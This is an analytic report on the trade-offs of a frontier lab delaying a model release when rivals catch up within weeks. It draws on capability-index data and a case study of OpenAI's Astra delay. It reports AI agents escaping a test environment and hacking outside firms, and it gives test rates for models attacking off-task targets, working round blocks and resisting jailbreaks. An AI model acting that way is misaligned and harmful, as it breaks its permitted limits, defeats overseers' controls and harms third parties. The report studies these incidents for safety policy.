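# What an AI lab gives up, and what it achieves, by delaying a release for safety when rivals catch up within weeks

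## The two claims about delay, and how to test them

A frontier lab is a company whose best AI models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A release delay here means that such a lab chooses to hold back a finished or nearly finished model from customers, perhaps to test it longer, to build safeguards against misuse, or to give the people who will have to defend against it some time to prepare. How much the lab loses by delaying and how much everyone else gains both depend on how soon a rival has a model just as good.

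Lately, rivals have caught up quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single measure of a model's general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led after it through June 2026, each for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that the top three models on its own index in mid-July 2026 came from three different labs and were within three points of one another. This pattern, in which rivals repeatedly overtake one another and none leads for long, is called leapfrogging.

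People draw two conclusions from leapfrogging. The costless claim is that a lab can now delay a model for safety while giving up almost nothing, since its lead would have vanished in weeks anyway. The futility claim is that delaying alone is pointless, since a rival will soon release an equivalent model.

The futility claim is the older of the two in public debate. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists common objections to a slowdown, including the worry that criticism will discourage the careful companies and "the reckless ones will get there first". In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks from technology, called on all labs to stop training runs for six months. No lab did, which Lawfare attributes to each lab's distrust that the others would follow.

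By 2026 the labs had more concrete reasons to wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes three developments. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company called for a coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. A petition from more than 1,200 lab employees, "Pacing the Frontier", followed a week later, and in August OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki was writing that no lab had solved alignment (getting a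 model's goals to match its developers' intentions) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days after Pachocki's post, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause".

### What each claim asserts

The costless claim needs three premises: (1) a model's time at the top, meaning how long it stays first on a ranking, is only weeks; (2) a lab earns most of the benefit of being ahead while it is still ahead; and (3) the delay does not make the lab's next model worse or later. If all three hold, a delay forfeits a few weeks of an advantage that was about to end.

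Premise (1) has good support, but the argument depends more on the other two. A short lead can still be valuable, and a delay takes up a larger share of it. Four weeks is about 8 percent of the 352 days GPT-4 spent at the top, but 57 percent of a seven-week lead. If customers who arrive during a lead tend to stay after it, a lab in a leapfrogging race may have more reason to protect each week than OpenAI had in 2023.

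The futility claim also has three premises: (1) a rival will soon have an equal capability; (2) the rival will release it, with weaker safeguards than the delaying lab would want; and (3) the harm depends on whether anyone has released the capability, and hardly on who released it. If premise (3) holds, then once the rival's model is out, the lab's model has almost no marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what rivals' models already cause.

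These premises imply that a delay gains only a little time, but that time may still be useful. If the rival needs seven weeks, the capability stays unreleased for seven weeks, during which software makers can do a fair amount of patching. Concluding that the delay is pointless requires the further premise that nobody will use the time well.

Anthropic makes a stronger argument, that a lone delay could do net harm. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, Anthropic says that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gives this as its reason for abandoning, in February 2026, an earlier promise to meet its safety standard whatever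 rivals did, though it adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". The argument holds only if a careful lab near the front makes the whole field safer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a milder claim, that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one and would change who the front-runner is.

The costless claim is about what the lab loses by delaying, and the futility claim is about what the world gains, so evidence for one does not settle the other. Both are true if a lab waits two weeks when a rival is days from releasing an equal model without protections, because the lab loses little and the world gains little. If the lab is instead a year ahead and waits six months, both are false. It gives up half a year of sales without an equal competitor, and nobody else exposes the public to the capability during that time. The best case for a lab is a delay that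 loses it little and is still useful. The worst is to keep waiting, with growing losses, after its rival has released.

The answer can also differ between risks from the same model. A few weeks' warning helps against cyberattacks, since defenders can use the model, or what its developer learns from it, to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. There is much less to patch against biological weapons. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that defence is probably at a greater disadvantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but also that a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hampering defenders much. For biological risks, a lab might therefore need good refusals more than extra time.

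### What a lab can hold back, and for how long

"Delay" can mean withholding a model from the public, keeping the lab's own staff and systems from using it, or stopping training. In practice, a lab can do one of these without the others. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that the public still could not use it four months later.

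The essay's author thinks this combination may be the wrong way round. A model that does AI research inside a lab helps to build its successor, so if it has bad goals, the damage may be under way long before any release. Meanwhile, outside researchers cannot study the model, the public does not see how fast AI is advancing, and a few people hold capabilities no one else has. The author tentatively advises delaying release only if the lab also slows development and internal use. But the author grants that holding back the first models with a real potential for catastrophic misuse probably lowers the risk in the short term, and misuse by strangers is the risk most release delays are meant to reduce.

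A training pause, which means stopping or postponing the training of a model, can lead to a release delay. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this was part of why Astra came out some weeks late. But a release delay need not involve a training pause, since a lab can hold back a finished model while it trains the next one at full speed.

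So it also matters whether a delay is one-off, meaning the lab makes up the time later, or lasting, meaning it pushes back every later model. Suppose a lab plans to release models in weeks 0, 12 and 24, and delays the first by four weeks. If the delay is one-off, the releases come in weeks 4, 12 and 24. If it is lasting, they come in weeks 4, 16 and 28, so every model is four weeks late. Holding back a finished model is usually closer to the one-off case, and stopping all training is usually closer to the lasting one. Real cases fall in between. After its two-week halt, for example, OpenAI went on with smaller-scale work under stricter controls but kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra waiting longer.

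### A worked example

Let R be the catch-up lag, the number of weeks from when one lab has a capability ready to release until a rival releases its equal. Let d be the release delay in weeks. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose R is fixed at 7, the rival releases on schedule without equal safeguards, and the delay is one-off.

If the lab waits 4 weeks, the world's exposure to the capability begins 4 weeks later, and the lab's lead shrinks from 7 weeks to 3. If it waits 12 weeks, exposure still begins in week 7, when the rival releases. The lab loses its whole lead and then goes 5 weeks with nothing on the market to match its rival.

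| Delay (d) | Exposure postponed | Lead left | Time behind the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 weeks | 0 weeks | 7 weeks | 0 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 0 weeks |
| 7 weeks | 7 weeks | 0 weeks | 0 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 7 weeks | 0 weeks | 5 weeks |

In general the benefit is min(d, R), the smaller of the two numbers. The lab leads by R − d weeks when d is less than R, and trails by d − R weeks when d is greater. Every week of delay worsens its position by a week, but the benefit stops growing once d reaches R.

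On these assumptions, the futility claim is wrong about the first seven weeks of delay and right about every week after that. It is also right about any lab that is already behind. If a rival already sells an equal model, R is zero, so min(d, R) is zero however long the lab waits. Because only a leading lab can gain time by delaying, some people argue that the "good" developers should stay ahead until the last minute and then use their lead for safety work, when AI can help most with it. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* doubts this strategy, objecting that the developer will always be weighing an uncertain disaster against a certain loss of profit, even at the last minute.

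The table shows the lab's loss only in weeks of lead. How much money three lost weeks are worth depends on customers and investors.

Epoch's median time at the top happens to be seven weeks, but R is a different quantity. Time at the top ends when any model scores higher, including one from the same lab. By the dates and scores in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5's 61 days at the top ended with OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, which scored about half a point more. A rival can also come close to matching a model without passing it. When the July figures came out, Claude Fable 5 had been first on the Artificial Analysis index since 9 June, but its lead had shrunk from four points to one.

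The example also leaves out the benefit of any safety work the lab does during the delay. Suppose four weeks are enough to build safeguards that work. The lab's own release in week 4 then exposes no one, and exposure begins only when the rival releases in week 7, so the lab gives up four weeks of its lead to protect people for seven. A delay can therefore achieve much more than the table implies if the lab uses it to finish a specific piece of safety work.

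### What the evidence has to check

The example assumes that the lab knows R. In reality it has to guess, which makes long delays less attractive. Suppose R is equally likely to be 3 or 11 weeks, still averaging 7. A 7-week delay then postpones exposure by either 3 or 7 weeks, 5 on average, and leaves the lab 4 weeks behind in half the cases. If R were certain to be 7, the same delay would postpone exposure by the full 7 weeks and would not leave the lab behind.

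R also depends on which rival is meant. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If the closed rivals protect their models well, the first poorly protected equal may be an open-weight model released about 17 weeks later. A 12-week delay then postpones exposure by the full 12 weeks, even though a closed rival takes the lab's lead in week 7. The lag that determines the delay's benefit is therefore different from the one that determines what the lab gives up.

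Rivals might also respond to a delay, either by waiting themselves or by hurrying to exploit the gap. Even if they don't change their plans, R may shift, because a public release helps competitors. As *Beware delaying public deployment* notes, they can use the new model in their own research or train on its outputs. Without that help, the rival may need more than seven weeks.

The costless claim also assumes that leads do not compound, so that being four weeks ahead today does not put a lab six weeks ahead next year. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its production systems, and expects compounding acceleration even if the model never learns to choose research directions well. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human work. If leads compound, losing a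 week of training or internal use sets a lab back by more than a week later on, so the costless claim fails first for those kinds of delay. A pure release delay does not affect the lab's internal use of the model. Anthropic also reports that human review of all that code has become a bottleneck, which slows the process. The leapfrogging up to mid-2026 suggests that no lab's lead had yet compounded enough to stop the others from catching up.

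The last assumption, that all risk comes from release, is already false. One of the two OpenAI models that took part in the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased, and *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it was an internal research prototype never intended for the public. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Even a long release delay does little against such accidents. The lab would have to hold back training or internal use, and the argument that rivals will soon catch up is weaker there than it is for misuse, because a competitor's equivalent model gives attackers a substitute for the one a lab withholds but does not make that lab's own escaped agents any less dangerous.

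## Release histories and estimates of the gap between labs

No lab publishes how long it takes to catch up with a rival, so outsiders have to estimate this from release dates and benchmark scores. They must convert a difference in scores into a difference in time, then allow for models that a lab had finished but not yet released.

### How a gap in points becomes a gap in months

Labs test their models on different benchmarks, so a plain average of each model's results would partly measure which tests its maker picked. To build the ECI, Epoch AI uses a method from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Every model gets a capability C. Every benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a, which is how sharply scores on it rise as models improve. The predicted score is

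score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and a much more capable one should score close to 100. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known results. Two models that share no benchmark are still on the same scale if other models link the two sets of tests. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150.

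To make the points mean something, Epoch AI also estimated how fast the best score rises. In data up to December 2025, two straight lines fit better than one, with a slope of about 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and about 15.5 since (90 percent interval 13 to 18). Scores from 2026 look consistent with the faster rate: the step from GPT-5 at 150.0 to GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 took 259 days, or about 15.9 points a year. Dividing a gap by the rate gives the time the frontier needs to cover it:

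months behind = 12 × gap in points / points per year

Epoch AI estimates that the gap between open-weight and closed models averaged 8 points between January and May 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 11. At a rate of 15.5 points a year, 8 points is equivalent to 6.2 months. Treating the rate as fixed and only the gap as uncertain gives a range of 5.4 to 8.5 months. Combining the smallest gap with the fastest rate gives 4.7 months, and combining the largest gap with the slowest rate gives 10.2, though both estimates are unlikely to be that far off at once.

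The four-month lag quoted earlier describes the same gap, but it is shorter because Epoch AI measured the time directly and used a lenient test. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months, which agrees with the conversion. Under the lenient test, the open model has plausibly equalled the leading model of four months earlier, but probably hasn't.

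At 15.5 points a year, one week is worth 0.3 points. A rival that is "within weeks" is therefore a point or two behind.

### Who has held first place

After GPT-4's long run, the models that stayed at the top longest in Epoch AI's history were o1 (98 days), o1-mini (96) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84). Epoch AI counted 17 models since February 2024 that each beat every earlier model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports this as the lead having "changed hands 17 times", but the count includes any model that overtook another from the same company.

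The new leader on this index often came from the same lab as the old one. Between September 2024, when o1-mini took first place from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and June 2026, Epoch AI's lists show 12 changes at the top. In seven of them, one OpenAI model replaced another. Google led twice, for 22 days with Gemini 2.5 Pro and for 23 days with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI led for the rest of the period, about 93 percent of it, and Anthropic did not regain first place.

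Part of OpenAI's dominance comes from its Pro models, which use more computing power on each answer. Without them, by the same scores, Claude Opus 4.7 would have led for a week in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 would have led from 9 June. OpenAI's rivals were often close behind, so which lab led sometimes depended on whether Pro models were counted.

The time another lab takes to score as high is more useful to a lab considering a delay. The table shows this time, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates, for the models that led the index from April 2025 onward and that another lab had matched by the end of June 2026.

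| Model | Released | Days at the top | First match from another lab | Weeks until the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 55 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 12 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 42 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 |
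| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 12 |

Rivals took a median of 11 weeks to match these models, longer than the median of about seven and a half weeks that the models spent at the top. A four-week delay would have been shorter than the lag in seven of the eight cases, while a 12-week delay would have been at least as long as the lag in six. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, is not included because no rival had matched it by the end of June, although Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points after 47 days.

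The lag also depends on which lab is ahead. For OpenAI's seven models, the median lag is 12 weeks. OpenAI matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro after only three weeks, and had matched Gemini 2.5 Pro just as quickly that spring. Two cases are very few, but if they are typical, a four-week delay would have used up Google's entire lead and about a third of OpenAI's.

### How many rivals are close

By the end of June 2026, only one lab was within weeks of OpenAI on the ECI, despite the leapfrogging. The next table lists the main releases from five American labs in Epoch AI's data since mid-2025, and converts the gap between each lab's best score and GPT-5.5 Pro's into time at 15.5 points a year.

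| Lab | Main releases | Best score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar 2026), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | 161.3 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov 2025), Opus 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June) | 161.0 | 1 week |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash (19 May) | 155.1 | 4.8 months |
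| Meta | Muse Spark (8 Apr 2026) | 154.6 | 5.2 months |
| xAI | Grok 4 (9 July 2025), Grok 4.3 Beta (17 Apr 2026) | 148.9 | 9.6 months |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, for example, came out on 11 December 2025 with a score of 154.7. Anthropic passed that score after 8 weeks and Google after 10. Meta's Muse Spark came within 0.2 points after 17 weeks. By the end of June, more than six months after the release, neither xAI nor any Chinese or open-weight developer had reached 154.7. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.2 Pro back, it would have faced competition at that level from only two companies in the first four months.

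The identity of the two companies can change quickly, because a lab falls steadily behind between releases and then jumps forward. On 4 February 2026, Anthropic's best model was 5.1 points, or about four months, behind the leader. The next day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and the gap between it and GPT-5.3 Codex, released the same day, was 0.3 points. Meta's jump was larger. Before Muse Spark, its best model with a score was Llama 4 Maverick, roughly 25 points and 20 months behind the leader. Afterwards, Meta was 3.3 points and less than three months behind. xAI fell further back, from about a month behind with Grok 4 in July 2025 to more than nine months behind a year later. A lab that estimated R in March 2026 from only the companies then near the front would have left out Meta.

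The June gaps may therefore be a poor guide to the end of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing models at a similar pace. By November, OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's users were working with Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls GPT-6.2 a huge leap in pretraining over GPT-5.2.

Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI compared the best Chinese model on each day with the history of the best American ones, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to late 2025, the Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. None had passed o3 when the analysis ended, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, nine months after o3's release. By June, the highest Chinese score was 153.2,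 from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max in May, about level with a model Google had released six months earlier.

The gap between Chinese and American models is largely the same as the gap between open-weight and closed models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. It doesn't appear to be shrinking. Epoch AI estimated an open-weight lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, compared with four in 2026. It gives two reasons to think its estimate is too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers focus more on the public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best models.

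A delay therefore reduces a lab's lead over one or two companies, which are only weeks behind. The delay's benefit can last until open-weight models catch up, which takes longer, but only if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all protect the capability adequately.

### Why release dates do not reveal R

The 11-week median measures the time between public releases. R starts earlier, when the first lab has the capability ready. Suppose a lab finishes a model in week 0, tests it as usual and releases it in week 4, and a rival releases an equally capable model in week 15. The public record shows a lag of 11 weeks, but R is 15. OpenAI's o3 is a real example. Epoch AI's table dates o3's publication to 20 December 2024, when OpenAI first presented it, and its release to 16 April 2025. Grok 4 matched o3 12 weeks after the release but 29 weeks after the presentation. If the December version was already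 as good as the one OpenAI released in April, the true lag was more than twice the lag between releases.

The record can also omit finished models. The history of first place shows OpenAI leading throughout the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was already using Claude Mythos internally. Epoch AI's data list an early Mythos preview without an official score, and Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that anyone wanting to place Mythos had to rely on outside estimates. The ranking may well have left out the most capable model in the world that spring. If so, OpenAI was behind when it appeared to be ahead, and by the argument of the previous section, a delay by OpenAI might have gained little or nothing.

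Rivals may also time their releases around each other's. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.1 came out two days before GPT-5. These could be coincidences, since both labs were releasing something every month or two. But if a lab holds a finished model until a competitor releases one, the gap between their release dates reflects marketing more than ability. That gap would also be unstable, because a rival that is ready in week 5 and would normally wait until week 11 can release earlier once it learns that the leader is delaying.

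Converting a gap in points to weeks doesn't avoid these problems. When GPT-5.2 Pro appeared, Anthropic's best public model was 5.1 points behind, which converts to 17 weeks, but Anthropic caught up in eight. Presumably a good part of Opus 4.6 already existed in December, so the gap between public models was much larger than the gap between the labs. The conversion also uses the frontier's rate of progress, although the rival's own rate determines R.

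Measurement error matters most when leads are as short as these. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change at the top, even if it is not statistically significant, and says that several stays at the top would be moderately longer if only significant changes counted. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with a confidence interval of 158.4 to 170.3, and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with an interval of 158.2 to 169.2. Each interval spans about nine months of progress at the usual rate, while the two scores differ by one week of progress. Some of the error probably affects both models alike, so the difference between them is less uncertain than either score, but it is still far too uncertain to tell which model is ahead.

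Both intervals extend much further up than down, and the formula suggests why. Once a model is well above a benchmark's difficulty, it scores near 100 percent however much more capable it is, so easy benchmarks can rule out a low capability but not a very high one. Only hard benchmarks separate the leaders, and there are few of them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an evaluation by the research organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that capabilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The index could therefore be slow to show a real lead at the top.

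Adding new results can change which lab led in the past. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.9 in the data behind its estimate for open-weight models. Those scores put Google in first place for two weeks from 19 February 2026. In the slightly later data behind the history of first place, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1 and never leads. Using the earlier scores instead would shorten the time until another lab matched GPT-5.3 Codex from ten weeks to two. Epoch AI says that such shifts rarely reorder the models much, which is true of the ranking as a whole, but individual lags of a few weeks are less robust.

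Finally, a single score for general capability can hide a long lead in one skill. Two models with equal ECI scores may differ greatly in what an attacker could do with them, as Claude Mythos's lead in exploiting software flaws suggests. Skills also improve at different rates. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three, around the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, built from a coding test called WeirdML V2, rose in a straight line. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. For a delay meant to prevent misuse, R should be the time until a rival releases a model that is equally capable in the dangerous skill, which could be months even when the gap in general capability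 is a week.

All these problems make the visible lag unreliable, but not all in the same direction. Unreleased models and early finishing dates can make R longer than it looks, or can mean that the apparent leader has no lead. If rivals are holding models in reserve, R is liable to shrink as soon as someone delays. A lab knows its own finishing dates and has a rough idea of its rivals', so it can estimate R better than outsiders can from the public record. For outsiders, 3 to 15 weeks is a fair range for the lag behind a leading model in 2025 and 2026, though it leaves out o3-pro.

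### Whether a week is worth more than it used to be

The figures above measure leads in time. If progress speeds up, the same number of weeks covers more capability, so a short lead may matter more to customers and attackers than it did in 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, which equals about 8 points of progress at 8.3 points a year. A seven-week lead at 15.5 points a year equals about 2 points, so leads have shrunk about sevenfold in time but only about fourfold in capability.

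Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest a much bigger change that year. They give the pretraining loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two line segments to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. By that measure, four weeks in late 2026 bring as much improvement as 28 weeks did before February.

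The sevenfold faster decline in pretraining loss doesn't mean that a week of delay now sets a lab back seven times as far. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterward, above all through reinforcement learning, and for several years most progress came from that later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The 22-point difference equals about 17 months of progress at the frontier. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The slow decline in loss before 2026 therefore understates how fast finished models were improving, and the sevenfold ratio overstates how much overall progress has sped up.

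The ECI, which scores finished models, has not shown a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, the text they write while working on a problem. METR describes the note containing this explanation as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research. Whether or not the explanation is right, the ECI is the better guide for judging a release delay, because customers and attackers use the finished model.

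The break in the loss may also be temporary or an artifact. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so that two years of accumulated research took effect at once. If so, the steep section shows OpenAI catching up, and the rate should fall again once it has. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve's shape is an artifact but gives two reasons it might be: OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the sample of code is small. With less than a year of data after the break, gw's explanation seems at least as plausible as a lasting sevenfold acceleration.

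*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, and it also falls over time. But labs use different data and split text into tokens differently, so their losses are hard to compare and don't yet show how far apart the labs are. For now, each curve mainly shows how one lab's pretraining has changed.

The labs have not sped up together, which complicates converting points to weeks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, argues that the faster ECI trend since 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar doubling only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores fit this. Anthropic's best public model gained 11.4 points between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 21 points a year. OpenAI gained 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. METR found an even steeper trend on a related index that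 included unreleased Anthropic models. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts that trend at 29 points a year and calculates that a 1.6-point gap would then equal about three weeks. At the frontier's usual 15.5 points a year, the same gap would equal more than five weeks.

A given gap in points gives the leader less time when a rival is improving fast. Whether faster progress everywhere would shorten R depends on what holds the followers back. If closing a gap takes a fixed amount of research, R shrinks when every lab's research speeds up. If followers mostly depend on what the leader has released, for instance by training on its outputs, R may stay the same while the capability gap over that period grows. Each week of delay would then hold back more capability, and each week of lead it used up would be a bigger loss to the leader.

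## OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026

OpenAI announced the delay while it was under way and published test results at the end, so outsiders can follow it closely. Two events led to the delay. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 7 August, it warned that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might be exceptionally capable at hacking.

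### From the warning to the release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks, sets a High and a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help; or
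- given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High. After several days of tests, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development at that threshold while it worked on safeguards. The delay was voluntary in that OpenAI had written the rule itself and could have changed it, as Anthropic had changed a comparable rule six months earlier.

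By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it built an attack that broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page.

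| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| After the break-in | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning |
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out Critical capability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI says Astra is Critical but its safeguards are good enough for release |
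| 3 September | Limited release to selected organisations |
| 4 September | Release reaches ChatGPT Plus subscribers |

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the limited release was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities first. Their head start was short, since Notebookcheck found that Plus subscribers had Astra a day later, though only in the Work and Codex products. By the following week, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, other companies could build on the model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

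The limited release came 27 days after the warning, but the delay may have been shorter or longer than that, because OpenAI never published a planned date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called the original timing unclear, though a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had told the administration it would delay. The delay was about three weeks if Astra had been due in mid-August, and about six if it had been due in late July.

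### What stopped and what went on

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. From 7 August, the company also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A significant number of these jobs were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first.

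Meanwhile, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. On 10 August it expanded a programme that supplies its existing hacking models to security firms (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). Its staff used Astra for weeks before the launch, though OpenAI slowed this internal use somewhat, as *Beware delaying public deployment* advises. New Astra models first had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted deployment.

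The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back cannot have delayed the September release, but it may have delayed later models. OpenAI did not say when the hold began. If it began with the disclosure on 21 July, it lasted 38 days, more than twice as long as the general pause. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

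### What the safety tests found

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous top model. The table gives the main results, most of them from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests | 59% | 91.5% | Requests designed to get past refusals |
| Attacked a target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% | Very hard hacking problems, no cyber safeguards |
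| Tried to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% | Simulated office work, no extra safeguards |
| Worked round an access warning | 64% | 19% | Simulated office work, no extra safeguards |
| Took a seriously unauthorised action | 0.135% | 0.063% | 54,218 simulated coding tasks |

The first row measures resistance to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI instructs attacker models to write prompts that defeat its earlier models, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had not used in training.

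Astra's failure rate of 8.5 percent is about a fifth of Sol's 41 percent, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 59 percent of the time against Astra and over 99 percent of the time against Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and the finished product has additional filters, so these numbers only illustrate why a high refusal rate for single requests is not enough.

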